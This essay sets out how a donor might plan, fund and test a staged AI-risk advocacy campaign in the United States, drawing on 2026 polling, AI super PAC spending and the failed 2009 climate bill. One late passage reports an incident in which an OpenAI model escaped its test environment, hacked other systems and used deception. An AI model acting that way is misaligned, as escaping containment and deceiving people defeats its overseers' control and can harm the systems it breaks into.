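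In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staffers, who tell members of Congress which issues they can safely ignore. Only 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 percent expected inflation to be.

Both surveys came before September, when warnings about AI's most dangerous capabilities got wide attention. AI may have moved up people's lists since then, but the higher October figure could also be due entirely to letting people choose several issues instead of one. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported in October that inflation had been the country's most important issue for four years and was now more important than ever. An AI campaign would have to compete with household bills for attention, much as the We campaign competed with the recession.

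Concern about AI has also been steady for longer than readers of the September headlines might think. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the rise probably had more to do with people seeing what AI could do than with any campaign. Gore had to persuade people that climate change was a problem, whereas half the public has already been uneasy about AI for three years but has not made it a voting issue.

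AI affects people more directly than climate change did in 2008. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points between 2025 and 2026, to 27 percent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night. He mentioned the film *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control AI. The designers of the We campaign thought most Americans felt just as helpless about the climate.

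AI also faces local opposition. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The climate campaign had no local issue that moved so many people to vote. But someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills and would be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere, which would not make the AI it runs safer. A safety campaign could easily recruit these voters and then find that they wanted something other than a safety law.

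### How far the parties have divided

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025. The Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, leaving the parties about level. Roser quotes figures for June 2026 of 56 percent among Democrats and 49 percent among Republicans.

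Democrats and Republicans differ more on questions about AI's speed and danger. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

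Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but these figures can't establish that, because YouGov surveys people who have volunteered for its panel, whereas AP-NORC recruits people at random. Roser avoids volunteer panels because they can give badly biased results.

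However, the theory of elite cues would predict such a change. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that in mid-September Donald Trump was attacking AI "doomers" online. This gave Republicans who trust him a new reason to think the worry was exaggerated.

In January 2007, the party gap on Pew's question about warming was 24 points, about the same size as the gap on AI. By October 2009, it had grown to 40 points. The similar starting point may be a coincidence, since the questions are so different, but the change in the warming gap shows how fast a moderate gap can widen.

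Most voters have not yet decided which party to follow on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21 percent trusted the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild describes, the Republicans led on AI by 42 percent to 40 percent, which is within the margin of error, and they led on no other issue. Rothschild finds that Trump wants to develop AI as fast as possible, other Republicans are more cautious, and Democrats call the issue urgent without agreeing on what to do.

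The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do," and that either party could gain by convincing people it had the right approach.

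He may be right, but climate change offered a similar opportunity in 2008, when McCain and Obama both promised to limit emissions. Within a year McCain was backing away because he feared a primary challenge. Voters keep agreeing only as long as politicians in both parties feel safe agreeing with them, and Trump has already given Republicans a reason to be careful about doing so.

### An industry on both sides

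The AI industry entered the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have existed only since 2010, so Gore's donors could not have used one in 2008. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, according to a count that Stan cites.

Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

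The networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent over 40 percent of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.

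Bores lost, although his side spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's $8 million did not get it a friendlier member of Congress. In Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, Bores says that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores has reason to look for something good in his defeat, but the coal lobby similarly used Gore's announced budget as proof that its cause was under attack.

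Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported. With Trump's approval rating in the thirties, many would probably have lost anyway.

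Sledge found that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, thinks the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". The super PACs may also prefer safe seats because candidates who are certain to win will be in Congress to remember who helped them, so the industry could gain influence even if it lost every close race.

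Supporters of the climate bill, mostly charities, had nothing like Public First. Supporters of AI regulation can now reward and punish politicians at elections, though they have yet to show that they can do it well.

The split among AI companies is less unusual, since oil companies were also on both sides of the climate bill. Fortune reports that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Brockman, however, funds a network that favours light regulation. ConocoPhillips supported an emissions cap in principle but opposed the House bill. AI companies that favour safety rules in general have not yet had to decide whether to spend money for or against a strict national law.

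### Donors with shares in AI companies

Much of the money for AI advocacy comes from people who own part of an AI company. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic itself has given millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that none of it goes towards elections. A wealthy donor to a new campaign could easily own part of an AI company too, as a founder, early investor or employee with shares.

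Gore's critics accused him of promoting a law that would make him richer. The effect of a safety law on an AI investor is harder to predict. A donor might have $100 million in shares in an AI company and give $10 million to an AI risk campaign. If the resulting law slows the company down and cuts its value by 10 percent, the donor loses $20 million in all. If the law hurts the company's rivals more and raises its value by 10 percent, the donor recovers the whole gift. Outsiders can't tell in advance which will happen, and the donor may not know either.

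Opponents can therefore say that a company already selling advanced AI wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. How easily a law can be defended against this charge depends on its details. New York's law exempts small competitors because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A national licence that every developer had to buy would be much harder to defend.

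Public First's backing has already affected how journalists describe it. Sledge's article, headlined with the claim that AI "tried to buy the midterms", treats both networks as examples of industry money. Stan calls their contest "the AI industry's spending fight". Public First and Leading the Future have opposite goals, but a reader who dislikes AI companies could easily conclude that both are corrupt. That is a serious handicap for Public First, whose most likely supporters distrust the industry.

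Secrecy about funding would make it worse. Leading the Future has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Most of the Alliance's early donors were also anonymous, which left people free to guess at their motives.

### Who would pay for the rules

Support for AI safety standards "even if they slowed development" (86 percent) was much higher than support for limits on emissions even if energy prices rose (50 percent), but the gap may not reflect stronger commitment. Nearly two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so most would see a slower pace as a benefit, whereas few people wanted higher electricity bills.

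A fairer test of support for AI rules would tell people what they might have to give up. When Leiserowitz and colleagues gave people a monthly price for cap and trade, support fell sharply. Opponents of AI rules have not yet put forward a comparable figure.

Opponents would struggle to produce such a figure for the existing state laws, because companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can write safety documents without noticeably raising prices. But limits on how fast or how far companies may develop AI could delay new medicines, reduce the value of pension funds that hold technology shares and put construction workers on data centres out of work. Opponents of the climate bill got their $3,100 figure from a misread study, so opponents of AI limits will not need strong evidence to produce a figure of their own.

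Opponents of slowing AI development can already argue, without citing a figure, that it would help China, as Trump does. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority for AI policy, while eight in ten wanted AI under human control. But Republicans cared more about China than Democrats did, so the argument may work best on the voters whose senators a campaign would most need.

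The benefits of an AI safety law are as hard to show as those of a climate law. If the law prevents a disaster, nobody can identify the people it saved. Workers who fear for their jobs might want a more immediate benefit, but a law against dangerous AI would not necessarily protect a truck driver's job from a safe self-driving truck.

### The laws and the votes

The We campaign began without a bill to support, and a national AI campaign would have to decide which law it wanted. Some states have already passed AI safety laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires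 published plans, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report an incident. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws are specific enough to put in an advertisement, but they require much less than the public says it wants, and none of their requirements makes a company slow down. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest developer that New York's law covers. Someone who joined a campaign because AI was moving too fast might feel cheated by a law about paperwork, as Repower America's recruits might have felt cheated by the House climate bill.

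A national law that did more would face the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate as the climate bill. Reaching 60 votes should be easier in some ways. Most of the undecided senators in 2009 had local coal or oil interests to protect, whereas the leading American AI developers are concentrated in California. Data centres are spread more widely, but so many voters dislike them that a senator may gain little by defending them. A Republican who voted for a safety law could also point to concern within the party, since just over half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

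The president is a bigger obstacle now than in 2009. Obama would have signed almost any climate bill that reached him. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. He might sign a weaker law, or accept one as part of a larger bill he wanted for other reasons. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI, so he has some reason to change his position. Without his agreement, a campaign for a national limit on AI would need more votes than the climate campaign did, even with a more supportive public.

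The threshold helps anyone trying to protect the state laws. Leading the Future wants Congress to override them, much as USCAP's companies wanted a single national law. Supporters of regulation could therefore offer to give up the state laws in exchange for real national rules, and the industry may accept. But they could also end up with weak national rules and no state laws. The climate bill lost 1Sky's support because of a similar concession over the EPA's authority.

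If the bargain on offer is bad, 41 senators can block it without the president's signature, even if the public cares more about the cost of living than about AI.

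## Planning and funding an AI risk campaign in stages

The Alliance announced a three-year budget before it had a bill to support or any evidence that its advertisements would change people's minds. A donor asked to fund a large AI risk campaign can avoid this by making the main decisions in order and paying for each stage only after the previous one has worked.

### The law and the people who must agree to it

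The donor should first write down one law or decision to seek and list the people whose support it would need. For a national limit on AI development, the list is 60 senators, a majority of the House and the president. Protecting the state safety laws takes only 41 senators. A donor who hasn't chosen between these goals can't tell which states matter or whether the budget is big enough.

The We campaign did not make a specific demand, partly to keep its coalition together. AI campaigners may lose fewer supporters by being specific than they fear. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to small groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports,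 whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

A campaign has good reason not to endorse a specific bill, because it may lose credibility if the bill fails. This could have happened to the Alliance if it had endorsed the Senate's climate bill in 2008. HCAN, the health reform coalition, avoided this problem by agreeing on principles that any acceptable bill had to meet. A call for a ban can also be too definite. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, which is easy to understand but has no obvious path to 60 votes in the Senate. The donor should worry if, after three months, the campaign's staff give different answers when asked what a senator should vote for.

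### The weakest link

Gore thought the public lacked urgency about climate change and expected politicians to stay "timid" without it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gore Starts $300-Million Advocacy Campaign* (2008). In 2026 most Americans already worry about AI, but few rank it among their top voting issues. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The weak points are therefore salience and contact, and a campaign that mainly makes people more worried would address the wrong problem.

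Worry does not easily turn into political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. An advertisement about job losses could frighten such people without leading them to call Congress.

However, concern may be shallower than the polls suggest. In Engagious's first round, conservatives were not convinced that they should fear a catastrophe. A campaign that skipped persuasion might lose them as soon as opponents replied. The donor can test how deep the concern is by asking new recruits to contact a legislator. If the list keeps growing but few recruits do this, the campaign is still recruiting people who agree but will not act.

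### Advertising, organising or lobbying

Where salience and contact are weak, most of the money should go to organisers and lobbyists in the states of undecided legislators. Skocpol describes how the large foundations funding the climate campaign instead followed a shared 2007 strategy document, *Design to Win*, and committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to a new foundation, ClimateWorks. None of that money built anything like HCAN, so the funders had no second plan when bargaining failed in the Senate. A donor can guard against this by giving part of the money to a group that disagrees with the main strategy.

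Experiments also give some support to local organising. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the education advocacy group 50CAN, concludes that constituents find it easier to get meetings with elected officials. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost never persuades meaningful numbers of people to change their vote in a general election. That finding applies less to AI campaigns, because voters in those elections had party labels to guide them, whereas most people have not yet decided which party to trust on AI.

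Advertising clearly reaches more people. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video that it paid a popular creator to make got 1.6 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Advertising is also quick, whereas a local organisation may need years to earn people's trust. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, focused its advertising on particular states. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which were electing a senator that year.

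Organising is going wrong if most people at meetings are paid staff, or if partner groups lend their names but not their people. HCAN's entry requirements discouraged groups from lending only their names.

### The legal vehicle

A charity that spent $300 million over three years could use only $750,000 of it, or a quarter of 1 percent, to ask the public to support a particular bill. The donor should therefore put most of the money into a 501(c)(4) advocacy group and use a charity for research and general education. The donor may also need a super PAC for election spending. Grist (2011) estimated that opponents of climate legislation outspent environmentalists ten to one on independent election spending in 2010.

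Successful lobbies often combine these forms. AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spends about $250 million a year across its charity, advocacy and political work, according to The Next Move's *This Political Movement Spends Billions*. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the network that Anthropic helps fund, has ties to three super PACs. It had more than $50 million in cash in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

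The tax deduction and reputation are both reasons to prefer a charity. Federal election law does not require Public First Action to name its donors, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes gifts from Anthropic and from OpenAI executives in a single total of more than $180 million in industry money. Election spending can also anger allies. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that some Democrats object to Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, because it opposes some Democratic candidates and could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

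The first sign that a donor has funded the wrong kind of organization will probably come from the lawyers. If the lawyers keep removing the bill's name from scripts while the charity still has plenty of money, too much of the gift went to the charity.

### Messengers who will stand by what they said

Gingrich's script committed him to nothing, and he later disowned the advertisement. Before filming, an AI campaign should ask its messengers to state the demand publicly in their own words. A politician who refuses, or agrees only after the campaign cuts the demand from the script, is likely to withdraw support when the issue becomes a political liability.

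Public First Action has chosen politicians who had already backed rules for AI. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a project featuring Byron Donalds, Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, all Republican members of Congress. More than $7 million of the money was for advertising. The campaign gives them something in return for their position, which the Alliance could not offer Gingrich. They could still change their minds if Trump turned on them.

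The heads of AI companies seem to be poor messengers for reaching conservatives. Engagious first based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

The best reason to use an unreliable messenger is that a celebrity or former party leader can get attention that a dependable junior senator can't. 50CAN also concludes that elected officials can shift opinion simply by taking a position. A short-lived endorsement may therefore do some good, but the donor should not build a year of advertising around it.

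A campaign needs different messengers for different audiences, but they all have to make the same demand. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting MAGA, Trump's political movement, and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Anyone can look up such advertisements in Google's public archive, so opponents could easily call a safety campaign dishonest if it sent conflicting messages like these.

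### Whether to announce the budget

The donor should announce who is paying and how much each stage will cost, but not the full pledge. When Gore announced $300 million, the coal lobby used the figure to raise money. Leading the Future's $100 million launch (Fortune, 2025) also helped its opponents raise money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating to the other side after seeing the network's early fundraising. By October 2026, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections.

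A large pledge may also shrink, and partners who had hired staff because of the announcement would have to lay them off. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

Still, announcing a large budget can frighten politicians, and that may be the purpose. Eliosoff worried that candidates would say nothing about AI for fear of a rich opponent. A safety campaign might want candidates on the other side to feel the same fear, but it would need the money ready to spend, because politicians soon notice an empty threat. If opponents cite the budget in fundraising letters more often than the press reports the campaign's demand, the announcement is helping the opponents.

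The Future of Life Institute said its campaign "could spend up to $8 million". That wording gives partners an idea of the scale without promising the whole amount.

### Tests and an evaluator who can publish bad news

The New York Times' *Gore Group Plans Ad Blitz on Global Warming* (2008) reports that Cathy Zoi, who ran the Alliance, hoped to match public service advertisements such as the one that showed an egg frying in a pan as "your brain on drugs". A donor needs to know what an advertisement changes, and the fact that people remember the egg advertisement decades later doesn't show that it kept anyone off drugs.

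Experts are not good at predicting which advertisements will persuade people. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. An advertisement one standard deviation above average was about 50 percent more persuasive than an average one. But theories about tone, emotion and messengers explained little of the difference, and features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020.

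A recent disagreement shows how a test can help. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, launched a cinema and outdoor campaign. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, rcc (2026, *rcc's Shortform*) objected that the campaign's video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. Caleb Biddulph replied that the video seemed fine, because many people already distrust AI companies. Either could be right, and MIRI could test the video by showing it to 2,000 people and an unrelated one to another 2,000. This would cost about $10,000, based on Hewitt and colleagues' figure of $2.50 per person.

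The researchers estimate from simulations that a Senate campaign with a media budget of $500,000 to $5 million should spend 10 to 13 percent of it on such experiments. A much larger campaign should spend a smaller share, because each additional advertisement is less likely to beat the best one so far. Producing 20 advertisements at $15,000 each and testing each on 2,000 people would cost $400,000, about 0.13 percent of $300 million. The donor can spend most of the testing money on measuring effects in randomly chosen media markets, which is harder.

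Survey tests can rank advertisements but greatly exaggerate their effects. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* compares an average change of 1.51 percentage points in a survey with about 0.015 points in the field, roughly a hundredth as much. The ranking might also change outside the survey, for example if one advertisement's effect fades faster than another's. Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of this.

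The donor should hire the evaluator directly, pay the same fee whatever the result and allow publication without the campaign's consent. Swayable, the company that ran the experiments, gave the researchers its complete archive and permission to publish any findings. The researchers filed their analysis plans in advance. But four of the eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, and an AI donor could insist on a more independent evaluator.

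Some groups set tests that are hard to fail. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the 2026 elections would show whether candidates who took AI industry money and opposed regulation lost, and whether people saw this as a central reason for their defeat. Many Republicans lost that year anyway, so to separate the causes, the group would have needed to interview voters before and after they learned about the money.

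### A $300 million pledge in three stages

Suppose a donor pledges $300 million over three years to win a national AI safety law. The shares below are illustrative and assume the public is not yet worried, so persuasion is a large part of the job.

| Millions of dollars | Stage 1, months 1–6 | Stage 2, months 7–18 | Stage 3, months 19–36 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | 9 | 7 | 24 | 8 percent |
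| Advertising | 10 | 45 | 65 | 120 | 40 percent |
| Field work and lobbying | 12 | 36 | 48 | 96 | 32 percent |
| Reserve, kept by the donor | – | – | – | 60 | 20 percent |
| **Total** | **30** | **90** | **120** | **300** | **100 percent** |

Stage 1 can begin once the agreement is signed, provided that it states the demand and lists the people who must agree to that demand. Stage 2 requires two results. First, concern must rise clearly more in markets with advertisements than in markets without them, in a test large enough to detect a two-point difference. Second, at least 5 percent of recruits in the target states must contact a senator when organisers ask them to.

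Stage 3 should start only if the rise in concern lasts for three months after advertising stops in some of the markets, and a third of the undecided senators on the list have taken a public step towards the law, such as sponsoring it or promising a vote. Rallies held and advertisements aired should not count towards starting any stage, because a group can always produce more of them. *Activism*, by the climate charity evaluator Giving Green, similarly separates building a campaign and taking action from their results.

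If the advertisements fail but recruits call, the donor can cancel the advertising and keep the organisers. If the advertisements work but recruits don't call, organisers should stop adding to the list and work through groups whose members already act together. If both fail, the campaign ends after spending $30 million, a tenth of the pledge. The donor should also pause the advertising if support for the law falls among Republicans in the advertising markets compared with Republicans elsewhere, because that would mean the advertising was dividing the parties.

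The usual test design has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point effect, so the donor would cancel advertising that works this well one time in five. Running a second test whenever the first finds no effect would reduce that risk to 4 percent. It would also raise the chance of continuing with useless advertisements from 2.5 to about 5 percent, which is a small drawback. The Alliance could have run such a test for about $2.2 million, so the Stage 1 budget could cover two.

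The reserve is for a sudden vote, an AI accident or an attack by opponents. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after passing $20 million to its affiliates. Sledge reported in October that the AI super PACs were able to change tactics when voters of both parties turned against the industry's spending.

### If concern is high but salience is low

In the United States of late 2026, the public is already worried, so the donor should move half of the advertising money to field work and lobbying:

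| Millions of dollars | Concern still low | Concern high, salience low |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 24 | 24 |
| Advertising | 120 | 60 |
| Field work and lobbying | 96 | 156 |
| Reserve | 60 | 60 |

If $36 million of the $156 million pays for lobbyists and lawyers, $120 million is left. At an assumed $120,000 a year each, including expenses, that pays for about 330 organisers for three years, or 28 in each of 12 states. That is four times as many in each state as Clean Energy Works had for the climate bill.

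The results needed to unlock each stage also change. Increased worry about AI should no longer count as success. For Stage 2, the share of people in the target states who name AI, unprompted, as their most important issue might have to rise by two percentage points more than in similar states. Recruits would still have to contact their senators.

The remaining advertisements should connect AI with issues people already vote on. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a similar disaster) did worst. This method measures which messages people prefer, but it can't show whether a message changes anyone's mind, or whether someone recruited through fear of losing their job would support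 a law against dangerous AI.

Engagious found a way to reintroduce warnings of catastrophe. Between its two rounds in July and August 2026, more details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. The firm replaced the company leaders' warnings with this story, which it told after describing harms that people already knew. Participants then found future dangers much more believable. There was no control group and the script had also changed in other ways, so the incident may not explain all of the change. But the two studies are compatible, since Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages a year earlier, without such a concrete example.

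### When testing takes too long

A donor who waits for proof may miss the vote. If the three-stage plan had started at Obama's inauguration in January 2009, Stage 1 would have ended in July, after the House passed the climate bill. Stage 2 would have ended in July 2010, as the Senate gave up, with $180 million still unspent. If the plan had instead started in April 2008, when the We campaign began, Stage 3 would have begun in October 2009, just as senators were taking up their bill. A staged campaign therefore needs an early start even more than HCAN did.

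A simple formula shows how much delay a test is worth. Let *p* be the chance that the opportunity closes while the donor waits, and *g* the proportion by which the test improves the campaign. Waiting is worthwhile if

(1 – *p*) × (1 + *g*) > 1

If testing makes the whole campaign 50 percent more effective, the donor can accept a risk of up to one in three. But if advertising is only a fifth of the budget, making the advertising 50 percent better improves the campaign by about 10 percent, and the acceptable risk falls to 9 percent. The formula leaves out the money a donor saves by stopping a useless campaign, which is another reason to test.

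The survey tests easily meet this standard because they take days. Trippenbach and colleagues collected their answers in two days. A market test takes months, and by the time it ends, an incident like the one in Engagious's study may have changed what people believe. The donor should therefore never make organisers wait for an advertising test. Field staff need contracts of at least two years, because few good organisers will move to Iowa for six months and local groups will not trust organisers who may soon leave. In the example, this means the donor commits some of the later field money at the start and accepts that it may be wasted.

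The agreement should also allow the donor to release the Stage 2 money early if a committee schedules a vote on the law, or if a serious accident makes Congress likely to act. Campaign staff will be tempted to see such an opening every few months, so someone outside the campaign should have to confirm it. Even then, the advertising should start in only half of the available markets, chosen at random, so that the test can continue.
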